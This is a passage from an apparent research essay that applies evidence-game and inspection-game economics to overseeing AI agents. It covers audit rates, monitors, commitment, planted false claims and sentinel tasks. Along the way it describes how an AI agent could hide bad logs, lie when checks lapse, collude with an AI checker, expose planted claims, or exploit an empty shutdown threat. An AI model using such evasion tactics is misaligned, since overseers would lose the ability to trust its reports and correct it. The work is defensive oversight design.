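Another of their examples uses competition to correct biases that the engineer doesn't know. Suppose two agents each spend from a budget and both know the right amount, but one wants to spend 0.25 too much and the other 0.25 too little. Each loses the square of its distance from the amount it wants. The engineer knows only that the biases are equal and opposite. If the engineer also deducts 4.5 times the square of the difference between their spending from each agent's payoff, each ends up only 0.025 from the right amount. A larger multiple would bring them closer. But if both agents want to overspend by 0.25,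 as two copies of one model might, they spend the same amount and the deduction has no effect.

### Putting a weak monitor in charge

A rival doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. In the last example from Bergemann and colleagues, as in their sandbagging model, the agent knows the right amount to spend, θ, but wants to spend θ + b. A weak monitor doesn't know θ but can see the agent's bias b, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor also has a bias, w, and wants the agent to spend θ + w.

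The engineer decides how much power to give the monitor. The table shows the engineer's average squared error when w = 0.1, based on the paper's formulas.

| What the monitor can do | Error if the agent is unbiased | Error if the agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent's choice in advance, or impose spending of 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit how much or how little the agent may spend | 0.003 | 0.063 |
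| Set a reward for each amount | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards can cancel the agent's bias completely, but it replaces that bias with its own. A monitor that can only approve or reject does no harm when the agent is unbiased, but it will also approve an agent with a bias of 0.3, because imposing 0.5 would usually be worse. With these numbers, the engineer should let the monitor only approve or reject if the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%, use spending limits if it is between about 9% and 12%, and let the monitor set rewards if it is higher.

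The engineer can do better by giving the monitor a fixed menu of reward rules, one for each bias the agent might have. Each rule cancels the bias the monitor reports. It also includes rewards for extreme amounts, which the agent will choose only if the monitor has misreported the agent's bias. If w is at most 0.1, the upper extreme must be more than 1.5 times the largest amount that could be right. The monitor also dislikes these extreme amounts, so it reports the agent's bias truthfully and the agent spends exactly θ. The engineer needs to know only a limit on the monitor's bias.

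This guarantee requires the monitor to read the agent's bias perfectly. If the monitor reports honestly but underestimates the bias by 0.05, the agent will choose the upper extreme one time in twenty. The engineer could block extreme amounts for safety, but that would remove the monitor's reason to be honest.

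## When can the overseer do without commitment?

Many of the rules so far depend on the engineer keeping a promise, such as to check ten claims even when nearly all are honest, or to give half a point to an agent that admits its work is untested. An AI may doubt such promises because it can't legally enforce them. When claims come with hard evidence, the engineer could instead promise nothing, read whatever the agent attaches, and give each task the credit it seems to deserve. How much accuracy does the engineer lose by not committing to a rule?

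### Why a promise may not help

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) show in *Evidence Games* that in a broad class of cases the overseer loses nothing by doing without commitment. Their example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean carries over to the coding agent. Half of all tasks have no log and are worth 60 points. A quarter have a log showing a value of 90, and a quarter have a log showing 30. The agent wants as much credit as possible. The engineer wants the credit to match the value, and their loss is the square of the difference.

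If the engineer makes no promises, the agent shows the logs with 90 and hides those with 30. Of the tasks that arrive without a log, two-thirds are worth 60 and one-third are worth 30, so the engineer credits each with the average, 50. This is a small example of Dye evidence. The table compares this case with three promises the engineer might make. A good log earns 90 points in every row.

| Credit for a log showing 30 | Credit for no log | What the agent does with a log showing 30 | Engineer's average loss |
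|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (no promise) | 50 (no promise) | Hides it | 150 |
| 30 | 60 | Hides it | 225 |
| 30 | 30 | Has no reason to hide it | 450 |
| 55 | 50 | Shows it | 206 |

To get the bad logs, the engineer has to give them at least as much credit as silence. But tasks with bad logs are worth less than tasks without logs, so the engineer wants to give them less credit. Whenever a bad log gets more credit than silence, the engineer can reduce the loss by lowering the credit for bad logs or raising the credit for silence, until the two are equal. The best equal credit is 50, which the agent already gets without any promise.

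Ben-Porath and colleagues explain more generally why promises don't help here. If the evidence reveals an agent's type exactly, the agent already gets the right credit. An agent worth more than the credit for silence would like to prove it but has no evidence, and a promise doesn't create any. An agent worth less may have evidence of that, but the engineer would have to give it extra credit for showing the evidence, when the only reason to want the evidence is to give the agent less credit.

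Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against them. The second row of the table shows the same kind of rule, in which the engineer treats every missing log as innocent, and this raises the average loss from 150 to 225. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to hold silence against a defendant, at least if the aim is to fit the punishment to the crime.

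### When nobody shows anything

A game without commitment can have several equilibria, and some are bad for the overseer. In a second example from Hart and colleagues, 20% of tasks have one good log and are worth 102, while 5% have both a good log and a bad one and are worth 42. The other tasks are as before. In one equilibrium, agents show every good log and hide every bad one. An agent who shows a good log then earns 90 on average, and an agent who shows nothing earns 50.

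In another equilibrium, no agent attaches anything and every task earns 60. An agent with a good log gains nothing by showing it, because the engineer would suspect the agent of hiding a bad one. This equilibrium requires the engineer to believe that at least 70% of the agents who show a good log are hiding a bad one, although only a fifth of the agents with a good log also have a bad one. The engineer's average loss is 594, compared with 294 in the first equilibrium.

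An engineer with commitment could avoid the bad equilibrium by announcing the credits in advance. Hart and colleagues avoid it by assuming that an agent shows everything it has when hiding some of it would earn the same credit, and that there is always a tiny chance an agent shows everything regardless, for example by attaching a file by mistake. If nobody normally attaches logs, a good log on its own most likely comes from an agent that has nothing else. The engineer therefore credits it with 102, and other agents with good logs start to show them too. Hart and colleagues prove that every equilibrium satisfying these assumptions gives the same credits as the best rule with commitment.

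For an AI, this is an assumption about its default behavior. It holds for a model that attaches all its logs unless it gains by hiding one, but it may not hold for a model that attaches nothing unless asked.

### How the overseer counts errors

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, give an example in which the value of commitment depends on what the overseer counts as an error. Each task is worth a whole number of points from 1 to 1,000. Tasks worth 1,000 never have a log and are twice as common as tasks of any other value. Every other task has a log that proves its value.

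Suppose first that the engineer cares only about being exactly right, so a near miss is as bad as any other error. Without commitment, they will credit 1,000, the most likely value, to any task without a log. No agent then attaches a log, and the engineer is right 0.2% of the time. If they can promise to credit zero instead, every agent that has a log will attach it, and the engineer is right 99.8% of the time. They would then rather break the promise, because they know that a task without a log is worth 1,000.

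Randomising helps a little here too. If the engineer gives a silent agent 1,000 points slightly less than one time in a thousand, and zero otherwise, silence earns less than 1 point on average. Agents with logs therefore still show them, and the engineer is occasionally right about the agents without logs.

Now suppose the loss is the squared error again. Crediting a task worth 1,000 with zero produces a very large loss, so the engineer does better by crediting silence with 1, which doesn't change what any agent gets by showing its log. Raising the credit to 2 is better still, even though agents with tasks worth 1 now hide their logs. Each further increase reduces the loss until the credit reaches about 61.8, the average value of the tasks worth 1,000 and those worth 61 or less. An engineer who made no promises would give the same credit.

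Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, shows that neither commitment nor randomisation helps the overseer if the overseer's payoff is a *concave* function of the agent's payoff, which means that the overseer never prefers a gamble to its average. Squared error has this property. Instead of tossing a coin between credits of 40 and 60, the engineer could give 50. The agent would get the same on average, and the engineer's average loss would fall by 100. An engineer who cares only about exact answers would rather gamble between two credits, one of which might be right, than give the average, which is certainly wrong.

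Sher's result extends one by Glazer and Rubinstein in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006) for a listener who can only accept or reject, such as an engineer who only decides whether to merge a change. They found that the listener's best rule never needs randomness, and that the listener would still want to follow it after hearing the speaker. This holds even if the speaker cannot present all its evidence at once.

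### Several agents at once

In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the result to an overseer, such as an engineer choosing one of several designs, who deals with several agents. Under their assumptions, an overseer without commitment can reach the outcome of the best rule in equilibrium, and the best rule never needs randomness. The best rule can also be chosen so that each agent does best by reporting truthfully and showing all its evidence, even if it knows the other agents' types and everything they have submitted.

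The equilibrium can be found by splitting the problem into imaginary games with one agent each. In each game, the engineer only estimates the value of that agent's design, aiming to minimize the squared error, and the agent wants the estimate to be as high as possible. In the real game, each agent uses the strategy from its own imaginary game, and the engineer adopts the design with the highest estimate.

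Suppose the values of model A's designs follow the pattern of 30, 60 and 90. Model B's designs are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 and have a log half the time. If neither model shows a log, the engineer estimates A's design at 50 and B's at about 41, and so adopts A's. B can win only by proving a value above 50, or above 90 if A has shown a log with 90. A is therefore the favoured agent, as in the rule for costly checks, but the engineer doesn't have to promise to favour A, because they are already adopting the design that looks best.

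A higher estimate never hurts a model's chance of winning, whatever its rival does. The engineer can therefore let the models submit in any order and read each other's logs. (Order mattered in the debates described earlier, but those debaters argued about the same facts and could show only part of their evidence.)

The proof that no rule does better runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the best rule with commitment, and group each agent's types by their chance of winning. The engineer can treat all types in a group alike, because averaging their treatment changes neither their chances of winning nor the engineer's payoff.
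2. In each imaginary game, let each type show only evidence that fits its own group. The engineer then learns at least which group the agent belongs to, which is enough to carry out the rule.
3. Suppose the engineer could now do better by departing from the rule. They could then have committed to a new rule that makes this departure with a small probability and otherwise follows the old one. Agents would still be honest, so the new rule would beat the best rule, which is impossible.
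4. Finally, check that no agent gains by showing evidence that step 2 ruled out.

The theorem holds even when agents want opposite things, as long as their preferences differ only in direction. For example, suppose the engineer is choosing an agent for a demanding job that half the candidates want and half would rather avoid, and suitability follows the pattern of 30, 60 and 90 in both halves. Agents that want the job hide logs showing 30, and agents that don't want it hide logs showing 90. The two effects cancel out, so the engineer should assume that a silent agent has average suitability, 60.

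It wouldn't help to ask the agents whether they want the job. If the engineer believed the answers, silence would earn an estimate of 50 for agents that say yes and 70 for agents that say no. Agents that want the job would then say no, and agents that don't would say yes. No promise improves on an estimate of 60. (The example assumes that agents couldn't have produced the bad logs by failing on purpose.)

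### Cases where promises do help

The theorem assumes that each agent's type is independent of the others' and that every agent can present all its evidence. Agents' preferences may differ only in direction, and the overseer's payoff must have a particular form. These assumptions could easily fail when the agents are AI systems.

Commitment can help the engineer when an agent wants a middling result. In an example from Hart and colleagues, half the tasks are worth 60 and have no log, and the other half are worth 30 and have a log that shows it. An agent with poor work wants credit as close as possible to 50, perhaps because more would bring harder tasks. Without commitment, it hides the log and every task earns 45. The engineer can do better by committing to give 30 when the agent shows the bad log and just over 70 when it shows no log. The agent then shows the log, because 30 is closer to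 50. The engineer's average loss falls from 225 to about 50, but they have to give over 70 to work they know is worth 60.

Without commitment, a threat to shut down an AI can be empty, as we can see by applying an example from the supplement to *Mechanisms with Evidence*. An agent wants access to one of two servers and can prove which one it wants, but the engineer wants to give it the other. Shutting the agent down is the worst outcome for both. If the engineer can commit to shutting down any agent that doesn't provide proof, the agent proves which server it wants and gets the other. Without commitment, the agent knows that the engineer would rather guess than shut it down, so it stays silent. If the engineer has no other information, the agent then gets the server it wants half the time.

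**Reward for a confession.** In another example from the supplement, half the agents are safe but can't prove it, and the other half are unsafe and hold a log that proves it. Every agent values access to the live servers at 1 point. The engineer gains 1 from each right decision about access and loses 1 from each wrong one. Giving an agent a point lowers the engineer's payoff by 0.4. With commitment, the engineer can promise a point to each agent that proves it is unsafe, and averages 0.8 per agent. Without commitment, the engineer would withhold the point after seeing the log, so the unsafe agents stay silent and the engineer averages zero.

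In the example with values of 30, 60 and 90, the engineer could reward a confession only with more credit, which they wanted to withhold. Here they can deny access and reward the confession with points. The half point for admitting that work is untested is a similar reward, so it also needs commitment.

**Agents that know about each other.** When the agents' types are correlated, the engineer may still manage without promises, but can no longer let the agents read each other's submissions. In an example adapted from the supplement, A's design is worth 10, 50 or 90, and only a design worth 50 has a log. B's design is worth 30 or 70, and B always has to reveal which. A's design is almost always worth 10 or 90, usually 10 when B's is worth 30 and 90 when B's is worth 70, as might happen with two copies of one model.

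If A shows no log, the engineer uses B's value to guess A's. They adopt B's design if it is worth 30, because A's is then probably worth 10, and they adopt A's if B's is worth 70. When A's design is worth 50, there is a 75% chance that B's is worth 30, so A does best by showing its log. But if A's design is worth 50 and A has seen that B's is worth 70, A will hide the log so that the engineer guesses its design is worth 90.

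**A form that accepts one log.** Without normality, a bad equilibrium can survive even if agents lean towards the truth. In an example adapted from Hart and colleagues, tasks are equally likely to be worth 0, 20 or 40. A task worth 0 has a speed log, a task worth 20 has a security log, and a task worth 40 has both, but the agent must attach exactly one. In one equilibrium, agents with tasks worth 40 attach the security log, so agents earn 30 for a security log and 0 for a speed log. In a second equilibrium, they attach the speed log, and agents earn 20 for either log. The engineer's average loss is four times as high in the second equilibrium.

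Agents with the best work cannot show everything, so a preference for showing everything doesn't rule out the second equilibrium. The engineer could rule it out by committing to the credits from the first equilibrium. The engineer would do better still by accepting both logs, because they would then learn every task's exact value.

### What happens with people

In *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment* (2025), Osun and Ozbay tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with a simple evidence game. One party has evidence about the quality of their work and chooses how much to disclose, but can't invent any. They want the highest reward possible, while the other party, who sets the reward, wants it to reflect the true quality. Osun and Ozbay compared a version where the second party set the reward after seeing the disclosed evidence with one where they committed in advance to a reward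 for each possible disclosure, including none.

In theory, the outcomes should have been the same with and without commitment. In the experiment, commitment led to higher rewards for the party with the evidence and to more accurate evaluations. Osun and Ozbay show that an aversion to lying can explain the difference. Someone who dislikes deceiving others may disclose bad evidence even if it lowers their reward. If the other party can commit to a reward scheme, they can design one that takes this into account.

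The numbers from the first example show how such a scheme could work. Suppose hiding a log feels as bad to the agent as losing 15 points. Without commitment, a log showing 30 earns 30 and silence earns 50, so hiding the log gains 20 points and is still worthwhile. But the engineer could promise 40 for the bad log and 55 for silence. Hiding it would then gain only 15 points, which is no longer worth the discomfort, and the engineer's average loss would fall from 150 to 37.5. They would have to give 40 points to work that they know is worth 30, so the scheme depends on the promise. (This explains the gain in accuracy but not the higher rewards, because the average credit stays at 60.)

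If training has given an AI a similar aversion to hiding evidence, an overseer could use it in the same way. The aversion would have to be weaker than the temptation to hide, because the overseer would not need to promise anything to an AI that always shows its logs.

The theory also requires the overseer to draw the right conclusion from silence, which can be difficult. In a simple disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out, and senders gained by withholding bad news. An engineer who credits silence with 60 instead of 50 makes the same mistake. An overseer who tends to be too trusting might therefore do better by working out the right credit for silence in advance and sticking to it, even where a perfectly rational overseer would gain nothing from commitment.

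### From evidence to costly checks

The favoured-agent rule is the best rule both when models hold logs and when the engineer has to pay for checks. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain why by turning some problems with costly checks into problems with Dye evidence. The earlier example had two models, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cost of 0.08 per check. The conversion takes four steps:

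1. Subtract the cost of a check, 0.08, from every value.
2. Add a bonus to the lowest type, just large enough to raise the average over all types by 0.08. The bonus is there because a better chance of winning for the lowest type lets the engineer check all the others less often.
3. Pretend that the lowest type has no evidence and that every other type can prove its value.
4. Find the credit for silence, as with missing logs.

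If all types below z stay silent, their adjusted values, including the bonus, contribute z²/2 − 0.08z + 0.08 to the overall average. These types are a share z of the total, so the score for silence is this amount divided by z. A type exactly at z must be indifferent between silence and proof, so the score for silence must also equal z − 0.08. Setting the two equal gives z² = 0.16, so z is 0.4 and the score for silence is 0.32, the same cut-off and score as in the original rule. The same method works when the engineer has several identical prizes to give out, or must assign a job that nobody wants.

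Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that not all of their other results carry over to costly checks. In particular, the conversion finds the best rule, but the engineer still needs commitment to follow it. Reading a log uses none of the budget, so an engineer who receives one will use it. But they would rather skip a costly check that only confirms an honest claim, and models that predict this will exaggerate.

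In their 2025 survey, Ben-Porath and colleagues describe how commitment has no value if the overseer has a best rule under which its payoff stays the same however the agent chooses between options it finds equally good. Hancart (2025) shows that commitment also has no value if the agent has a finite number of strategies and the best payoff the overseer can get from a rule changes continuously as the rule changes.

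Random checks meet neither condition. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, an agent facing a 10% chance of a check is indifferent between honesty and lying, but the engineer does much better if the agent is honest. If the chance drops to 9.9%, every agent with untested work gains by lying, so the engineer's payoff falls abruptly.

An AI agent with a signed log needs to expect only that the engineer overseeing it will read the log and then act in their own interest. If verifying the agent's claim takes resources, the agent has to believe that the engineer will run checks they would rather skip. An engineer who can't make credible promises should therefore try to have more claims come with evidence, for example by having the test server sign a log of every run. Even a machine-checked proof leaves the engineer one laborious check, which is reading the formal statement.

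## Why would an overseer keep checking an AI that seems honest?

Once an audit rule makes the agent honest, an engineer who isn't committed to the rule would rather skip the checks, and an agent that expects this will start lying again. How much the agent then lies, and how much the engineer still checks, depends on what each could gain or lose.

### The inspection game

Economists study this as the *inspection game*. The agent decides whether to lie and the engineer decides whether to check, each without seeing the other's choice. Suppose a check takes one hour (c = 1) and an undetected lie causes 20 hours of repairs (H = 20). As before, g = 1 and F = 9.

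If a share q of claims is false, the engineer loses q·H hours on average by skipping a check, while doing the check takes c hours. The engineer is indifferent between checking and skipping when q = c/H, which is 5%. The agent is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the probability of a check is g/(g + F), which is 10%. No other combination is stable. If the agent lied less than 5% of the time, the engineer would stop checking and the agent would lie more. If it lied more than 5% of the time, the engineer would check everything and the agent would stop lying.

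In equilibrium, the agent lies 5% of the time and the engineer checks 10% of claims. Per claim, the engineer spends 0.1 hours on checks and 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9 hours on repairs, for a total of 1 hour. They would lose just as much time by checking every claim. An engineer who could commit to a checking rate in advance could check slightly more than 10% of claims, face no lies and lose only about 0.1 hours per claim.

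The table shows what happens if the penalty rises to 19.

| Penalty | Commitment? | Claims checked | Claims that are false | Loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 19 | No | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 9 | Yes | just over 10% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 19 | Yes | just over 5% | 0% | 0.05 |

Without commitment, a higher penalty halves the checking and leaves the lying unchanged. The share of false claims depends only on c and H, because it must be just high enough for the engineer to be willing to check. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

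People don't quite behave this way. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the higher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%, but both fell. Inspectors cut back less than the theory predicts, so thieves faced a higher expected punishment. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits in people's strategic reasoning, so an overseer can't count on the same effect with agents or automated checkers that respond to incentives more precisely.

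When an overseer can commit in advance to checking, the best audit contracts set each penalty at either zero or its maximum, and audit errors only do harm. Pollrich (2015), in *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, finds that neither result holds without that commitment, because intermediate penalties and imperfect audits can both give the overseer more reason to check.

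### Habits that keep checks going

Real regulators keep inspecting firms that rarely offend. In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2015) explain this by the cost of starting and stopping inspections. A regulator that has learned a market and assigned staff to it would have to pay to move them elsewhere and again to bring them back. After it catches a firm, other firms therefore expect it to stay for a while, and they offend less or not at all. These periods of reduced offending disappear as the switching costs shrink.

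In this model, a higher penalty can increase offending in the long run, because the regulator inspects less often, catches fewer firms and so sets off fewer quiet periods. The model also suggests that cheap automated checks have a drawback. An engineer who can turn them off and on with one setting has almost no switching costs, and so loses this reason to keep them running.

### Promising only part of the rule

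In *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997), a buyer doesn't know whether a supplier's costs are high or low and can't commit to auditing. The contract therefore has to give the buyer a reason to audit and the supplier a reason to comply. Under the best contract, a high-cost supplier produces more than it would if the buyer knew its costs, and audits are more likely than if the buyer could commit to them. The two results are related because a supplier that falsely claims high costs gains more when it can overcharge for more units.

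An overseer may be able to make some promises but not others. Ahmadzadeh's *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* separates promises about checks from promises about what the overseer does afterwards. The paper's example is a regulator setting a pollution limit for a firm, but the model also fits an engineer setting a computing budget for an agent.

Suppose each task is worth 1 and needs a budget that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows how much the task needs and wants as large a budget as possible. If the budget is too small, the agent can't do the task and nobody gains anything. If it is too large, the engineer loses the square of the excess. A check costs 0.16 and reveals how much the task needs.

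If the engineer must either always or never check a given message, the best rule is to give 0.4 to an agent that doesn't ask for a check. The engineer checks an agent that asks, then gives it exactly what it needs. Agents that need less than 0.4 prefer not to ask, because they get more than they need without a check.

The engineer will be tempted to break this rule. When an agent asks for a check, the engineer knows that it needs between 0.4 and 1. Giving it 1 without checking wastes only 0.12 on average, less than the cost of the check. But if the engineer does that, every agent will ask for a check. Either of two promises solves the problem:

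- **A promise about budgets.** The engineer commits to giving nothing to an agent that asks for a check and doesn't get one. Skipping the check would then save 0.16 but lose a task worth 1, so the engineer checks.
- **A promise about checks.** The engineer commits to checking every agent that asks. Afterwards they can choose the budget freely, and they will want to give exactly what the task needs.

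| What the engineer can promise | Budget without a check | Tasks checked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 69% | 0.121 |
| Budgets only, or checks only | 0.40 | 60% | 0.117 |

As in Khalil's model, the engineer checks more often without commitment. The unchecked budget is lower, so more agents with middling needs ask for a check. The needs of those who ask then vary more, and the engineer would lose more by guessing them than by checking.

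An engineer who could promise both budgets and checks would do better still, by checking at random and rewarding confirmed claims. Ahmadzadeh finds that random checks bring no improvement when the engineer can promise only one of the two. For example, an engineer who has promised checks but not budgets has no reason to reward a confirmed claim once the check has shown the exact need.

A promise about budgets can be better than a promise about checks when some tasks are worth less than a check. The engineer would like to turn these tasks down without checking. But an engineer who can promise only checks may be tempted to raise the unchecked budget to get them done after all, which would be wasteful for the small ones. To remove the temptation, the engineer may have to check some tasks that aren't worth checking. A promise about budgets avoids these checks.

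The loss without any promise is small here because a check is useful even when the agent is honest. The agent asks for a check without saying how much it needs, so the engineer can still learn that amount by checking. If the agent truthfully said it needed 0.6, the engineer could give it 0.6 and skip the check.

Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, builds a contract on this idea. A supplier reports its costs to a mediator, who picks a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The buyer sees the contract but not the report, so it stays uncertain enough for an audit to be worthwhile. An engineer could use software as the mediator, but would have to avoid looking at the agent's report.

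### Paying someone else to check

A company could also hand the checks to someone who gains by catching lies. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a government that can make binding promises only about the totals of its tax audits, because the public can't see the details of how it spends the audit budget. They find that the government can do as well as one with full commitment if it hands the audits to a manager whose pay depends on those totals, but does worse if it keeps control and promises the same totals itself.

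In the inspection game, suppose the company pays a separate checker the equivalent of 100 hours for each exposed lie. The checker isn't otherwise paid for its time and doesn't care about repairs, so it is willing to check when at least 1% of claims are false. The agent lies 1% of the time instead of 5%. The company spends 0.1 hours per claim on rewards and 0.18 on repairs, so its loss falls from 1 hour per claim to 0.28.

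A reward for catching lies can tempt the checker to condemn true claims. Dilmé and Garrett mention the police department in Ferguson, Missouri, which the US Department of Justice criticised for focusing on raising revenue from tickets. Rechecking condemned claims, which guards against false alarms, would help here too.

Collusion is a bigger threat. In *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud. They see this as an argument for independent external auditors. An AI checker that shares the agent's aims may collude even without a bribe.

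### When human reviewers stop looking

The same problem affects people who review an AI's work. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will look almost as accurate as one who reads carefully.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies workers who correct an AI's answers. In its simplest example, a worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs e²/2 and catches a mistake by the AI with probability e. If the worker earns R for each correct answer, extra effort increases the worker's pay only when the AI is wrong, so the best effort is R times the AI's error rate. For the worker to catch 80% of mistakes, R must be 8 at an error rate of 10%, 80 at 1% and 800 at 0.1%.

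Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit under any scheme in which pay depends only on accuracy and never falls as the number of correct answers rises. Such schemes include bonuses for high scores, random spot checks and comparisons with other workers.

They propose *sentinel tasks*, in which the employer already knows the right answer and deliberately makes the AI give a wrong one. The worker earns a bonus for each sentinel they correct. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is b, the worker's best level of effort in the example is ρ·b, however accurate the AI is. With sentinels in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, the worker catches 80% of mistakes and earns an average of 0.64 per task. More generally, the worker raises effort until the cost of a little more effort equals the resulting increase in the chance of catching a mistake, multiplied by ρ and by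 the worker's utility from the bonus.

They also tested the method on survey data about US politicians and on protein structure data. Its estimates were as precise as those from other ways of choosing which items people should label, but cost about 80% less on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. But the workers were simulated and followed the effort formula exactly, so the savings don't show how real people would respond.

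Automated checkers can also have an incentive to skip checks. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) studies networks that pay computers to verify each other's work. It proves that if verification has a cost, honest work always passes and a verifier can report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule has an equilibrium in which everyone is certain to be honest. If nobody cheats, a verifier can skip the work and report "success" every time.

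The standard remedy is to insert *flags*, planted items that a verifier earns a reward for finding. This works on lazy verifiers if the expected reward covers the cost of checking. For example, if 2% of items are flags, checking a flagged item reveals the flag 80% of the time, and each check costs 1, the reward must be at least 1/(0.02 × 0.8) = 62.5. Verifiers may also lie about what they found, and without a central authority it is hard to tell who is right. Zhao and colleagues pay verifiers according to how their reports compare with one another, which keeps honesty worthwhile as long as only a small share of verifiers are malicious or colluding.

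The engineer doesn't need these comparisons because they know where the planted claims are. Suppose the company adds false claims, making up slightly over 1% of the total, and pays the separate checker 100 for each false claim it finds. Checking is then worthwhile even if the agent never lies. The company allows the checker 11 checks per 100 claims, which is enough to deter the agent.

| Who checks | Agent's claims that are false | Company's loss per claim |
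|---|---|---|
| An engineer without commitment | 5% | 1 |
| A separate checker, paid for each exposed lie | 1% | 0.28 |
| The same checker, with planted false claims | 0% | about 0.11 |
| An engineer with commitment | 0% | about 0.1 |

Planted claims therefore come close to replacing the engineer's promise, although the table leaves out the resources needed to make them. They don't work when the engineer checks claims personally, because the engineer knows which ones are planted. They also have to look like the agent's own work, or the checker will examine only the claims that look planted. An agent that colludes with the checker can defeat the scheme by pointing out its own claims, because the checker then knows the rest are planted.

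### How to bind an overseer, and how the binding fails

Software can choose the claims at random and block a release until someone has checked them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who commits to a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other side sees each one as it happens.

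For the engineer's day of 100 claims and ten checks, with g = 1, F = 9 and an agent that the engineer removes once caught, the formulas give an 8% chance of a check on the first claim. The agent stays honest until it has seen the tenth check, then lies in every remaining claim, an average of about 1.9 lies a day. Without the wheel, the engineer would, loosely speaking, save checks for moments when a lie seems more likely, and the agent would lie throughout the day. If a caught lie does no harm, the engineer's average loss would then equal the loss from 8.2 undetected lies. The engineer could prevent the lies at the end of the day by waiting until all 100 claims have arrived before choosing which ten to check.

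Someone with access to the software can still turn it off, most likely just before a deadline. If the agent has access, it may be able to see or influence the draw. Software also can't ensure that the checker pays attention. Approvals without comments, like those He and colleagues counted, would satisfy a rule that only requires a sign-off.

An overseer can announce how often it checks and publish a record of the results. Pollrich notes that it is extremely difficult to monitor whether an overseer is following a random audit policy, since any single skipped check could be due to chance. A long record is more informative because, at a rate of 10%, the overseer should make about 100 checks per 1,000 claims, and fewer than 80 would be suspicious. A fixed number of checks per day is even easier to verify.

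The record should include checks that confirm a claim. If an agent hears only about exposed lies, it will hear nothing while everyone is honest, so it can't tell whether the checks have stopped.

Published rules can also fail because of money or politics. Ahmadzadeh gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose emission standards have the force of law but whose inspection budget depends on Congress each year. The agency therefore can't promise a rate of inspection. The European Union's carbon market required accredited auditors to verify emissions, but between 2005 and 2007 governments gave in to industry and handed out so many free permits that their price fell almost to zero. An AI developer could similarly check every claim as promised and then release the model whatever the checks found.

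An outside auditor doesn't share the developer's wish to save time on checks. But if the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to renew its contract, the auditor may come to depend on the developer's approval. Paying the auditor from a fund that the developer doesn't control would reduce this dependence, and planted false claims would show whether the auditor is still checking. The auditor also needs its own access to the agent's logs, because a developer that chooses which claims to hand over can leave out those it doesn't want checked.

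## Do language models respond to checks as the theory predicts?

The deterrence condition describes an agent that weighs the gain from lying against the risk. A language model can come to behave like this agent in two different ways.

The model may reason about the rule. Suppose the engineer says they check one claim in ten and deduct 9 points for an exposed lie. This deters the model only if it believes the engineer, works out that lying won't raise its expected score, and prefers a higher score. "Preference" here means whatever makes the model choose one report over another, given its beliefs. A researcher can look for such a preference by changing the model's beliefs and seeing whether its choice changes too.

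Training may also make lies rarer even if the model doesn't reason about the rule or know that anyone checks, as long as lies score worse on average than honest answers. But the model has to try both kinds of answer during training, and it has to stay honest once nobody is scoring its answers. In this case, a "preference" for honesty means only that training has made honest answers more likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" in this sense.

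The announced check rate and the actual rate in training can have opposite effects on lying. Suppose the engineer announces a check rate of 10% but checks only 2% of claims during training, and a lie gains g = 1 point if unchecked and loses F = 9 points if checked. A model that reasons from the announcement expects a lie to earn 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 points. But the lies it tells in training earn 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8 points on average, so training makes them more common.

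### How people respond to random audits

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides a standard of comparison from an experiment on more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, the experimenters sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

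The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports and 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports. These third-party reports play roughly the same role for the tax office as signed test logs do for the engineer. Third parties report 95% of income, so overall evasion is only about 2%. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a 2010 summary by the American economics research organisation NBER, attributes this low rate more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

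Kleven and colleagues found that after an audit, people reported substantially more of the income they could cheat on. The letters also raised the amount reported, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. The letters changed only what people believed, so these taxpayers must have reasoned about the audits, at least roughly.

### Telling a model about the audit rule

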